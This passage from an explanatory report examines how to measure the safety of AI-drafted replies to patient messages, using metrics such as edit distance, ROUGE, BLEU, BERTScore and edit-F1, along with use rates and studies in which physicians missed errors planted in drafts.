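To fill in the table properly, a study needs people other than the raters to check the drafts for errors. These reviewers should not know how anyone rated the drafts, and they should have a saved copy of the record and enough time to work out what a good reply would say. If they check only a random sample of the unflagged drafts, they can use it to estimate the total. For example, two errors in a sample of 200 drafts imply about nine errors among all 900 unflagged drafts.

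Such a study has to be large. If 4 percent of drafts have a serious error, checking 1,000 drafts yields about 40 errors. If the raters flagged 30 of them, the estimated sensitivity would be 75 percent, but with so few errors the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 86 percent. With a better model that makes a tenth as many serious errors, the team would have to check 10,000 drafts for the same precision. Researchers can use fewer drafts if they plant errors in them and observe what clinicians do. In a simulation with 20 primary care physicians, between 35 and 45 percent of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025).

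Some teams have come close to an independent check. Sharma and colleagues had doctors answer each of 144 questions in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft directly, and by telling the model how to change it. A separate group of ophthalmologists then rated every answer for accuracy, completeness and likely harm, without knowing how it had been written. When editing directly, the doctors changed 34 drafts and left 110 unchanged. The raters judged these 144 answers harmful seven times, compared with 14 times for the answers written from scratch. But the researchers reported only the total, so we don't know how many of the seven ratings were for unchanged drafts. A lack of editing was a good sign of safety if none were, but a poor one if most were.

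The UC Davis team also had both editing data and error ratings. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited, and in a separate exercise they found an error that risked serious harm in 19 of 356 notes. The software's vendor supplied the editing figures. Taylor and colleagues are still investigating how those figures relate to the error ratings, so it is unknown whether any of the unedited notes had a serious error.

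A detailed list of errors doesn't solve the problem if the person who lists them also rates the document. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents for patients, sets out seven categories of error, including omissions and contradictions. The treating physician rates the quality of each document and lists its errors on the same form. The categories will help the physician remember what to look for, but any error the physician misses will be missing from the list and will also make the quality rating too high.

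### Harmless rewrites and dangerous single words

Even if raters noticed everything, the amount of editing would be a poor measure of danger, because many edits have nothing to do with safety. Sharma and colleagues counted 142 edits across the two conditions in which the Indian ophthalmologists worked from drafts. Fewer than one in five (27) corrected wrong or ambiguous content, and the rest were 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions and nine rewordings.

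One of the ophthalmologists said that if a patient asked about swimming after surgery, he would simply answer no, or "not for the first month". The model would give the same answer in a long, formal paragraph. A doctor who replaced that paragraph with one line could honestly rate the change as "major editing", even though both versions would keep the patient out of the water. Similarly, doctors in the urology study found only 47 percent of ChatGPT's replies acceptable but, as Hu and colleagues note, judged the potential for harm to be minimal. Most of the rejected replies must have failed for other reasons, such as being incomplete or unhelpful.

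The opposite mismatch occurs when a single word makes a draft dangerous, as in the methotrexate reply. The UC Davis physicians found similarly small errors in AI-drafted notes and rated their severity from 0 to 5. Taylor and colleagues list one note that called an electrocardiogram an echocardiogram, an error that received a 2. Another note wrongly said that a patient should continue her current dose of the diabetes drug metformin, and that error received a 5. Correcting either takes a few words at most, so we can't tell the confusing error from the dangerous one by the amount of editing.

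A hospital can't fix both mismatches by moving the threshold. If it flags only drafts rated as needing "major" edits, the methotrexate draft passes even when the rater sees the error, because fixing it is a minor edit. If it flags drafts that need any edit, it catches that one but also flags every draft with a stiff paragraph. Guo and colleagues report that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used, so this lower threshold would not help a hospital choose which drafts to check. Asking raters a separate question about harm avoids this trade-off for the errors they notice, but it doesn't help with those they overlook.

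Clinicians also leave in some advice they disagree with. One ophthalmologist read in a draft that patients could wash their hair after one week. He would have told them to wait two, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". Other doctors in the study did the same. A rating of "none" can therefore mean that the draft is good, that the rater missed a problem, or that the rater saw one and thought it too small to fix. Few of the problems that raters knowingly leave may be dangerous, but the scale records all three cases the same way.

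### Why omissions are the hardest case

According to *For the record*, a review of speech-based documentation tools, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A rater who ticks "no editing" implies that the reply needs nothing else, but she can only know that if she has thought about what else it might need.

A doctor is less likely to notice what a fluent draft leaves out, because the draft supplies an answer before she has formed her own. Most of the harmful drafts in the Boston study mishandled the urgency of the case, so the missing sentence was often the one telling the patient to come in. The doctors did add some of these sentences. Chen and colleagues found that doctors typically inserted phrases such as "to come in" and tended to cut passive ones such as "it is important".

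When the six oncologists edited GPT-4's drafts, they may not have added enough advice to come in. The replies they wrote from scratch were more likely to include that advice than the drafts were. Their edited replies were closer to the drafts than to the unaided ones. Edited replies also recommended urgent visits less often than unaided ones, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The unaided doctors may sometimes have been too cautious, and they often disagreed with one another. But Chen and colleagues suspect that some doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own. A doctor who has done that won't notice what the draft omits, so the rating won't reflect the omission.

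The UC Davis pilot shows that raters can find omissions when they have something to compare a draft with. The physicians had been in the room for the visit, usually only a few hours earlier. Their form also had a question about whether the draft left out anything they would have included if they had written the note themselves. Omissions were the most common error, found in 18 percent of notes, compared with 11.5 percent for invented content. Only seven of the 64 omissions were rated 4 or 5 for severity, against nine of the 41 inventions, so most of the missing material was minor. A nurse who opens a message from a patient she has never met has no memory of a visit to compare the draft with, but the same question might still help her, because it makes her imagine her own reply.

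### Google's study of physician oversight

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, carried out something closer to an independent check. They tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot AMIE. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text but must not give personal medical advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads both, edits them as needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

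Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. They went through each one three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same rules and also wrote a note and a message. Twenty experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A separate panel of physicians compared the original and edited versions with an answer key for the scenario.

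The overseeing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3 percent), but this includes messages they edited first, so it doesn't measure how safe the original drafts were. They felt there was no clinically significant reason to edit the message in only 33 scenarios (55 percent). They also rated each section of the notes separately. On average across all sections and all three kinds of interviewer, they thought 40 percent needed edits that were likely to be clinically relevant. For the treatment and testing plan in g-AMIE's notes, the figure was 50 percent.

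The panel did not find the edited versions clearly better, as it should have if edits were a reliable sign of error. The edits did not improve the diagnoses in 56 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They improved the advice about follow-up but generally worsened the choice of tests. In 26 scenarios, or 43.3 percent, the panel thought the overseeing physician had not edited the message appropriately.

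These results don't prove that the edits were bad. G-AMIE's diagnoses were already good, which left little to improve. Many edits shortened the text, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the panel may have preferred the longer version. Vedadi and colleagues add that the overseers had no training in the task and that some wrote with billing or other clinicians in mind. The study does show that experienced physicians can disagree widely about what needs editing, even when they have all read the full conversation. A hospital that treats one physician's view as the truth about safety needs a reason for choosing that view.

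### Messages, sections and sentences

The g-AMIE figures also show how much the result depends on what the clinician is asked to rate. Suppose each case has five parts, four sections of a note and a message, and each part needs a clinically relevant edit 40 percent of the time. If the problems all occur in the same cases, 60 percent of cases need no such edit. If they occur independently, about 8 percent (0.6⁵) need none. The average for sections is the same either way. Rating sentences can be even more misleading. If every message has 20 sentences and exactly one of them is dangerous, no message is safe to send even though 95 percent of the sentences are fine.

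A patient acts on the whole message, so the message is the right unit for a safety figure. Ratings of sections or sentences are useful for finding what to fix. Comparing a percentage of messages from one system with a percentage of sections from another doesn't show which system did better.

In one of Google's published examples, a 47-year-old woman, played by an actor, described burning stomach pain and vomit that looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. G-AMIE's draft recommended an urgent endoscopy and medicine to reduce stomach acid. Before sending the message, the overseeing physician added that she should go to hospital without waiting for the appointment if the vomiting returned or she noticed blood. The message counts as one of the 56 acceptances, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that the draft lacked emergency advice for someone who might be bleeding internally.

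The woman had also mentioned taking ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers and make them bleed, yet neither the draft's recommendations nor the physician's addition included advice to stop taking it. A nurse practitioner's plan for the same scenario did include avoiding drugs of that type. A score based on individual sentences would have missed the lack of both emergency advice and a warning about ibuprofen, because the draft had no sentence about either for a rater to mark.

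## Measuring the edits clinicians make

A hospital can measure how far each draft differs from the message the patient received, instead of asking clinicians for ratings. The records system keeps both texts, so a program can easily compare them for every message, but the resulting number is hard to interpret.

### Edit distance

Edit distance, the measure from the Boston study, is usually the number of characters inserted, deleted or substituted. For example, a hypothetical draft for a patient whose doctor has prescribed 10 mg of amitriptyline for nerve pain might read, "Take 100 mg of amitriptyline at bedtime. Please reach out if you have any other questions."

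Suppose an AI-drafted message gives a dose of 100 mg when the correct dose is 10 mg. A reviewer who corrects it deletes one zero, so the edit distance is 1. (Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" also gives an edit distance of 1.) Another reviewer misses the error but deletes the closing sentence as unnecessary. That removes 50 characters, including the space before the sentence, so the second reviewer's edit distance is fifty times as large.

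Longer messages leave room for more edits, so researchers usually adjust for length. They often divide the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, so that identical texts score 1. The 90-character amitriptyline draft scores 0.99 after a clinician corrects the dose and 0.44 after a clinician deletes the closing sentence.

In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) scored the similarity between drafts and sent messages from a pilot at UW Health in Wisconsin on a scale from 0 to 1. Their version of edit distance also counts swapping two neighbouring characters as a single edit. They called a pair "nearly identical" if it scored at least 0.975 and "different" if it scored below about 0.67. By those cut-offs, the reviewer who prevented the overdose sent a message "nearly identical" to the draft,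 while the reviewer who did not prevent it sent a "different" one.

### Word overlap and meaning

Other scores count shared words. ROUGE-1, in the form relevant here, is the share of words in the sent message that also occur in the draft. BLEU-1 is roughly the share of words in the draft that also occur in the sent message, with a penalty if the draft is shorter than the sent message. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing for gaps.

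The amitriptyline draft has 16 words. Correcting the dose changes one of them, so ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 are both 0.94. If the reviewer instead deletes the closing sentence, all seven remaining words come from the draft, so ROUGE-1 is 1, but BLEU-1 is only 0.44. ROUGE-1 can therefore be high even when the reviewer deletes more than half the draft.

The two scores also disagree on real messages. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital. It used a BLEU-1 score of 0.1 to separate replies that kept a meaningful part of the draft from replies that didn't, and described those below the line as having less than a 10 percent word match. But those replies had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.58, so the "10 percent" can't be taken literally. BLEU's treatment of short texts may explain some of the gap.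 When clinicians started from a blank page, the median ROUGE-1 score was 0.16, a rough indication of how much two replies to the same message overlap anyway.

Word overlap doesn't show which words clinicians kept. In examples from one trial that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians kept a draft's pleasantries and made substantive edits elsewhere.

BERTScore is meant to compare the meanings of two texts. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. The program then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "Doctor" and "physician" count as close, whereas ROUGE and BLEU treat them as unrelated. But "10" and "100" also tend to count as close, because they appear in the same kinds of sentence.

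*Poetic or Prosaic?*, a preprint about 30 primary care physicians at a large academic health system, reports all three kinds of score for the drafts physicians used. BLEU averaged 0.49 and ROUGE-L 0.60, while BERTScore was above 0.9. BERTScores often bunch near the top of the scale even for loosely related texts, so this doesn't necessarily mean the texts nearly matched in meaning. The preprint also reports that BERTScores correlated strongly with physicians' blinded judgements of how effective and safe the messages were. This supports using BERTScore as a general measure of quality, but it is weaker evidence that the score detects rare dangers, because a score can track physicians' judgements across hundreds of ordinary messages and still fail to flag one with the wrong dose.

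In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, editing changed 31.5 percent of the text in AI-written hospital summaries, by edit distance, but a measure of meaning changed by only 2.4 percent. For summaries written by physicians, the figures were 44.8 and 4.9 percent. These averages don't show whether most of the edits were about style or whether the measure of meaning barely registers small changes that matter.

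In one exchange from the Dutch study, a patient who had caught norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft said to wait until the three weeks in which the virus can remain in the stool had passed. The clinician rewrote almost everything, adding sympathy and an explanation of what might follow a high result, and advised waiting four weeks. Most of the rewriting had little to do with this one-week change in the instruction.

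### The Dartmouth method

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, by Parker Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth College, sets out a method that counts sentences of content instead of characters or words. It compares a draft with a reply that a clinician wrote separately, in four steps:

1. Split the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, have a language model search the draft for content the clinician would not need to rewrite. If the model finds some, count a match. If it doesn't, count an expected addition.
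3. Remove all the matching content from the draft, and count the sentences that remain as expected deletions.
4. Combine the counts into a score called edit-F1.

The last step uses two fractions. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers:

precision = matches / (matches + expected deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + expected additions)

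edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has eight sentences and the clinician's reply has five. Two of the five match a sentence in the draft, perhaps an apology for the patient's nausea and an offer of an appointment. To turn the draft into her reply, the clinician would have to delete six sentences and add three. Precision is 2/8, or 0.25, recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and edit-F1 is 0.31.

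Seegmiller and colleagues trained the matching model on 450 examples they labelled by hand, with clinicians deciding the difficult ones. On 50 further examples, the model agreed with the human labels 96 percent of the time about whether the draft contained a match.

Edit-F1 has been described as the expected reduction in editing if additions and deletions count equally. This is true only when compared with deleting the entire draft and then writing the entire reply, which is an odd baseline. In the example, that would take 13 changes, while editing the draft takes nine, or 31 percent fewer. But a clinician who starts from a blank page has nothing to delete and writes only five sentences. If deleting a sentence took as much effort as writing one, this draft would nearly double her work. If deletions took no effort, it would save her 40 percent, which is the recall. The actual effect is probably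 in between, since cutting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, though she has to read it first.

### What the models scored

The researchers started with about 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural health system and reserved all but 2,000 for adapting the models. They built three test sets. For the first, four nurses wrote replies to 300 real messages as if they had unlimited time. The second paired 300 real messages with the replies clinicians had sent at the time. The third had 100 semi-synthetic messages, which a language model wrote in the style of real ones so the team could publish them.

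Three of the models (Llama 3, Aloe and Qwen3) were small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. The team tested the other three (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) only on the semi-synthetic messages, to protect patients' privacy. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

The best edit-F1 scores, both on the semi-synthetic messages, were 0.26 for Gemini, with a prompt that explained what a good reply may contain, and 0.25 for a specially trained version of Qwen3. On the real messages, the small models averaged only 0.09 to 0.15, depending on how the team had adapted them, and nobody tested the large models. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news article about the study, says that adapting AI to individual physicians can reduce editing by 26 percent. That figure appears to be Gemini's score, with the odd baseline left out, and Gemini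 worked from general instructions rather than any particular physician's habits.

Some of the low scores reflect a real weakness in the drafts. Before adaptation, 2 percent of the small models' drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36 percent of clinicians' replies. Explanations or assessments of the patient's condition appeared in 89 percent of the drafts and 34 percent of the clinicians' replies. In one case that Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. The physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

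### A colleague's reply as the draft

To see how closely clinicians agree, Seegmiller and colleagues had a physician and two nurses reply to the same 40 semi-synthetic messages. They then scored each reply as if it were a draft for each of the other two clinicians, which gave 240 comparisons. The average edit-F1 was 0.24, so Gemini's drafts resembled a clinician's reply about as closely as a colleague's reply did.

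One patient in the set had allergies that over-the-counter medicines weren't relieving. One clinician asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked six questions, suggested an appointment and told the patient to call the triage nurses if the symptoms got worse. Neither reply contains an obvious mistake, but turning either into the other would take a lot of editing. If an experienced colleague's reply would need this much editing, heavy editing of an AI draft is poor evidence that the draft was wrong, because much of the editing must come from personal practice.

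Three clinicians are a small sample, and some of their differences may reflect the different jobs of doctors and nurses. Personal practice can also be harmful. No message got advice from all three clinicians about what to do if symptoms got worse. All three left it out for 47 percent of messages, and they were split on the rest. Some clinicians told the researchers that such advice burdens patients more than it helps them. Leaving it out may be reasonable for itchy eyes, but the invented reply about the swollen calf was dangerous because it didn't tell the patient to get help. A hospital can't dismiss an edit as a matter of taste just because clinicians differ about it.

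Records of real editing also suggest that habit affects how much clinicians change. At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that the average share of words physicians changed in AI-drafted visit notes ranged from 1.9 percent for one physician to 69.3 percent for another. The type of work explains some of this variation, as the median was 8.3 percent in family practice and 34.4 percent among ear, nose and throat doctors. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they edited notes to make them sound professional, to cut repetition and to fit the layout of the records system.

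*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Poursoltan and colleagues found edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent, while messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each. A hospital that adds up all its edits will mix many changes to appointments with fewer, slower changes to medical content. It would learn more about safety by separately counting edits that change a dose, a drug name or the time by which a patient should be seen.

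### How many drafts clinicians use

An edit distance means little without the use rate, the share of drafts that clinicians take as the starting point of their reply. Published use rates run from about 3 to 58 percent, partly because researchers divide by different things:

| Source | Denominator | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, on a pilot with 119 clinicians and assistants | 21,323 drafts generated | 12% |
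| Afshar and colleagues, 27 physicians | 7,605 drafts generated | 1,327 (17.5%) |
| *Poetic or Prosaic?*, 30 physicians | 66,200 drafts generated | 2,264 (3.4%) |
| The same drafts | 21,073 drafts shown to physicians | 2,264 (10.7%) |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, 100 clinicians | 919 replies sent | 529 (58%) |

The preprint's two rows describe the same physicians using the same drafts. More than two-thirds of the drafts never appeared on a physician's screen, partly because the health system switched the tool on in stages, so the 10.7 percent figure better reflects what physicians thought of the drafts.

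The New York study has a similar problem, because its use rate could be a share of all drafts or a share of replies. The tool drafted replies to more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* gives a use rate of 19.4 percent, but 80 percent of the messages received no reply. If 19.4 percent were a share of all drafts, clinicians would have used a draft for nearly every reply they sent, which is hard to believe. It is probably a share of replies, which would mean they used about 4 percent of all drafts.

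The Dutch hospital's 58 percent is the highest figure, but it counts every reply for which the clinician chose to start with the draft. In 302 of those 529 replies, the BLEU-1 score was below 0.1, and the researchers suspect that some clinicians opened the draft by accident. The other 227, or 25 percent of the 919 replies, kept a substantial part of the draft and had a median ROUGE-1 score of 0.86. The researchers conclude that the drafts are useful when clinicians consider them suitable, but they selected these 227 replies for their overlap with the draft, so a high score was almost guaranteed. Use varied between specialties, from 21 percent of replies in oncology to all 27 replies in orthopaedics, although every specialty had the same prompts.

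The use rate also depends on who receives the drafts. In Wisconsin, it rose to 35.8 percent (920 of 2,573 drafts) after 17 nurses joined the pilot and the staff had more training.

### How many drafts go out unedited

The share of drafts sent unedited is the most important figure for safety, but hardly anyone has published it. The best count for messages is still from the 2023 Wisconsin pilot, where Afshar and colleagues found that 202 of the 7,605 drafts (2.6 percent) were sent identical or nearly identical to the model's text. Only 18 of those were identical.

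The 2.6 percent understates how often physicians sent drafts largely unedited, because most of the 7,605 drafts were never used. Of the 1,327 drafts they did use, physicians sent about 15 percent with little or no editing and about 1 percent with none. At the other extreme, at least 623 of the used drafts, or 47 percent, fell into the "different" category.

None of the 2026 studies cited here reports how often clinicians send AI-drafted messages unedited in live use. The closest figure is from UC Davis, where physicians left 14.9 percent of visit notes unedited, but it may not be typical because the vendor reported editing data for only about an eighth of the notes. A hospital that wants its own rate will have to calculate it from its logs, and should report exact copies separately from near copies.

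Logs contain even less information about the drafts clinicians don't use. According to TechTarget, the New York researchers acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether clinicians read those drafts.

### Why a fall in editing is ambiguous

Suppose a hospital finds that its clinicians edit drafts half as much in December as they did in January. The vendor may say that the drafts have improved. But clinicians who have seen hundreds of good drafts may also have stopped checking them carefully. Here are invented figures for 1,000 used drafts a month, counting only edits that correct an error:

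| | Drafts with an error | Share of errors corrected | Corrections in the log | Errors sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| December, if drafts improved | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| December, if checking weakened | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

The log shows 40 corrections in both December scenarios, but patients receive half as many errors as in January in one and three times as many in the other. Drafts could also improve while reviewers become less careful, since better drafts could make reviewers less careful.

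Clinicians may also come to accept wording and advice they would not have chosen. One of the Indian ophthalmologists in the study by Sharma and colleagues said that the model's answers "can manipulate our thinking". The doctors' answers averaged 90 characters when they wrote from scratch and 335 when they started from a draft, even though most of their edits shortened the text. The edit distance was zero for most of those drafts, but the doctors had sent something very different from what they would have written.

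The same pattern can appear when clinicians change which drafts they use. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, physicians kept more of the drafts' text after the team refined the prompts, but they used fewer drafts as the year went on. The new prompts may have improved the drafts. Physicians may also have stopped using the drafts that needed the most work, which would have raised the average amount of text they kept even if the drafts were no better.

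Other signals are inconclusive. When the Wisconsin team rewrote its prompt, the share of drafts to which physicians gave a "thumbs down" fell from 12.0 to 8.2 percent. But physicians did not use more of the drafts, and after adjusting for differences between physicians, Afshar and colleagues found that use had declined slightly. The team thought physicians might have made up their minds about the tool before it improved.

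The time stamps in the log can reveal the worst cases. If a clinician opens a message with a 100-word draft and sends the reply four seconds later, she hasn't read the draft. A longer gap is much weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have been reading the chart or answering the phone. In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 53 seconds between last viewing the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They probably spent some of the extra time reading the draft, but the log doesn't record how critically they read it.

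To find out why editing has fallen, a hospital could run a monthly independent check like the one described earlier, using the model's unedited drafts. In the invented example, the checkers would find errors in about 5 percent of the used drafts if the model had improved, and in about 10 percent if it had not. If the checkers keep finding errors at the same rate while corrections in the log fall by half, the reviewers are missing more errors.

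## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Researchers can measure how often clinicians miss errors by planting mistakes in drafts, asking clinicians to review the drafts, and checking whether the mistakes are still in the messages they send.

### Twenty physicians and four errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory published a test of this kind in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington and gave each 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written draft reply. The physicians edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them.

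Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained an error. One misspelt the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal without prompt treatment.

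PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch four errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, some of them must have edited the draft and left the error in:

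| What physicians did with each erroneous draft | Physicians out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 to 9 |
| Edited it but left the error in | 4 to 8 |
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 |

The middle row matters most for anyone who wants to use edits as a sign of safety. Of the 11 to 13 physicians who changed an erroneous draft, between 36 and 62 percent left the error in place. An edit was therefore little better than a coin toss as a sign that the physician had removed the error. A hospital that audited only its unedited messages would have overlooked between a third and a half of the errors that physicians missed.

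In a survey, 18 of the 20 physicians also said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 said the drafts were safe to use. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a fictitious patient a message containing an error. They may have meant that the drafts were safe if a doctor checked them, or been thinking of the 14 drafts without a planted error. Even so, physicians' general impressions of safety were a poor guide to whether they had let an error through.

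### How far the miss rate carries over

With 20 physicians, the figures are imprecise. Thirteen misses out of 20 is 65 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 82 percent. For the 15 who missed the ketoacidosis, it runs from about 53 to 89 percent. The two ranges overlap so much that the study can't show which errors are harder to spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is some evidence that omissions aren't especially hard for human reviewers to catch, but it rests on very few errors of each kind.

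The small number of errors is a bigger problem than the small number of physicians. Even with 2,000 physicians, the study would have measured the miss rate for only these four errors, and errors differ in how serious they are. For example, a misspelled drug name may not be worth correcting if the drug is still recognisable, but it could be dangerous if it spells the name of a different drug.

It is also unclear whether the physicians were more or less careful than usual. They may have hurried because nobody could be harmed, or taken more care because they knew researchers would read their replies. They seem to have relied on the drafts more than clinicians did in the live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed. However, 22 percent of the simulated drafts had an error, and if errors are rarer in practice, reviewers may be less alert to them.

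All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the study doesn't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, though some probably would have. A hospital can use the miss rate to judge how well review works as a safety check, but not how much the drafts contributed to the misses.

Reviewers can do much better than this in other settings. *For the record* cites research on speech recognition notes in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A doctor checking her own dictation has two advantages over someone reviewing a fluent draft reply to a stranger's message: she knows what she said, and a misheard word often makes nonsense of the sentence.

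### How drafts change doctors' advice

A draft can also influence a doctor without containing an obvious mistake. In the Boston oncology study, Chen and colleagues measured how often two doctors who answered the same message included the same kinds of content, using Cohen's kappa:

| Content of the reply | Kappa, written from scratch | Kappa, edited from a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation of the condition | −0.02 | 0.90 |
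| Question to the patient | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| What to do if something happens or gets worse | −0.08 | 0.70 |
| Advice to come in, without urgency | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Advice to get care the same day | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Average of all categories | 0.10 | 0.52 |

Agreement between doctors rose from almost none to a moderate level. Chen and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, because patients with the same problem would get more consistent advice. But two doctors who leave the same paragraph in place will agree on it even if neither thought much about it, and even if it is wrong.

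Same-day care is the exception. Doctors agreed about it more than about anything else when they wrote from scratch, but when they edited drafts, it had the second-lowest agreement of the categories Chen and colleagues could measure. This may be because some doctors added advice to come in while others accepted the draft's milder advice. It could also be chance, since only 56 messages had replies from two doctors and few replies are likely to have recommended urgent care.

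These results are also relevant to the safeguard of having two clinicians check every draft. If both start from the same text, the second check is less useful than an independent opinion.

The Indian ophthalmologists studied by Sharma and colleagues also wrote some answers unaided, which allows a fuller comparison of their three ways of working:

| | From scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the model |
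|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | Not applicable | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | Not applicable | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Ratings of "harmful" from other doctors | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Other ophthalmologists rated the answers that began as drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. This is the best argument for using drafts even when review is imperfect, because a patient whose doctor misses an error in a draft might have received a worse answer from the same doctor unaided. However, the doctors' own answers were very short, which probably lowered their completeness ratings. The questions were also general, so nobody had to check a patient's record.

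The times suggest that doctors accept drafts quickly. The averages in the table imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each of the 110 drafts they left unchanged when editing directly. The drafts were roughly 60 words long and would take about 15 seconds to read, leaving about six seconds to think about what might be missing.

Instructing the model led doctors to change more drafts but introduced a new source of error. In five cases, the model didn't do what the doctor had asked. One doctor told it to remove the third sentence and it deleted the second. The screen highlighted every change in colour, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes. In a message about medicines, deleting the wrong sentence could remove a warning, so a clinic that adopts this method should keep the highlighting.

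The doctors caught some errors. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. The doctor editing by hand corrected this to say that surgeons do use needles for some steps, and the doctor instructing the model had the sentence removed. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so we can't work out what share of errors the doctors missed.

### Trials that gave doctors wrong advice

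Randomised trials have tested the effect of deliberately wrong advice on diagnosis rather than messages to patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

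Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases with flawed advice, the difference on those three was about 28 points.

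The trial shows that wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained, but it doesn't show that they would have done better with no advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations, so part of the difference between the groups comes from losing good help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* partly addresses this limitation with a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

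In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when doctors defer to AI. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's response and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the response, and could change their answer. The study was not a randomised trial, and the researchers used the system's own errors rather than planting them.

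The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (64.6 percent). They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a wrong answer that seems to have support may also be more plausible in other ways. Still, the physicians gave up the right answer about a third of the time even though they had already written it down, and a reviewer who reads the draft first may not have an answer of her own.

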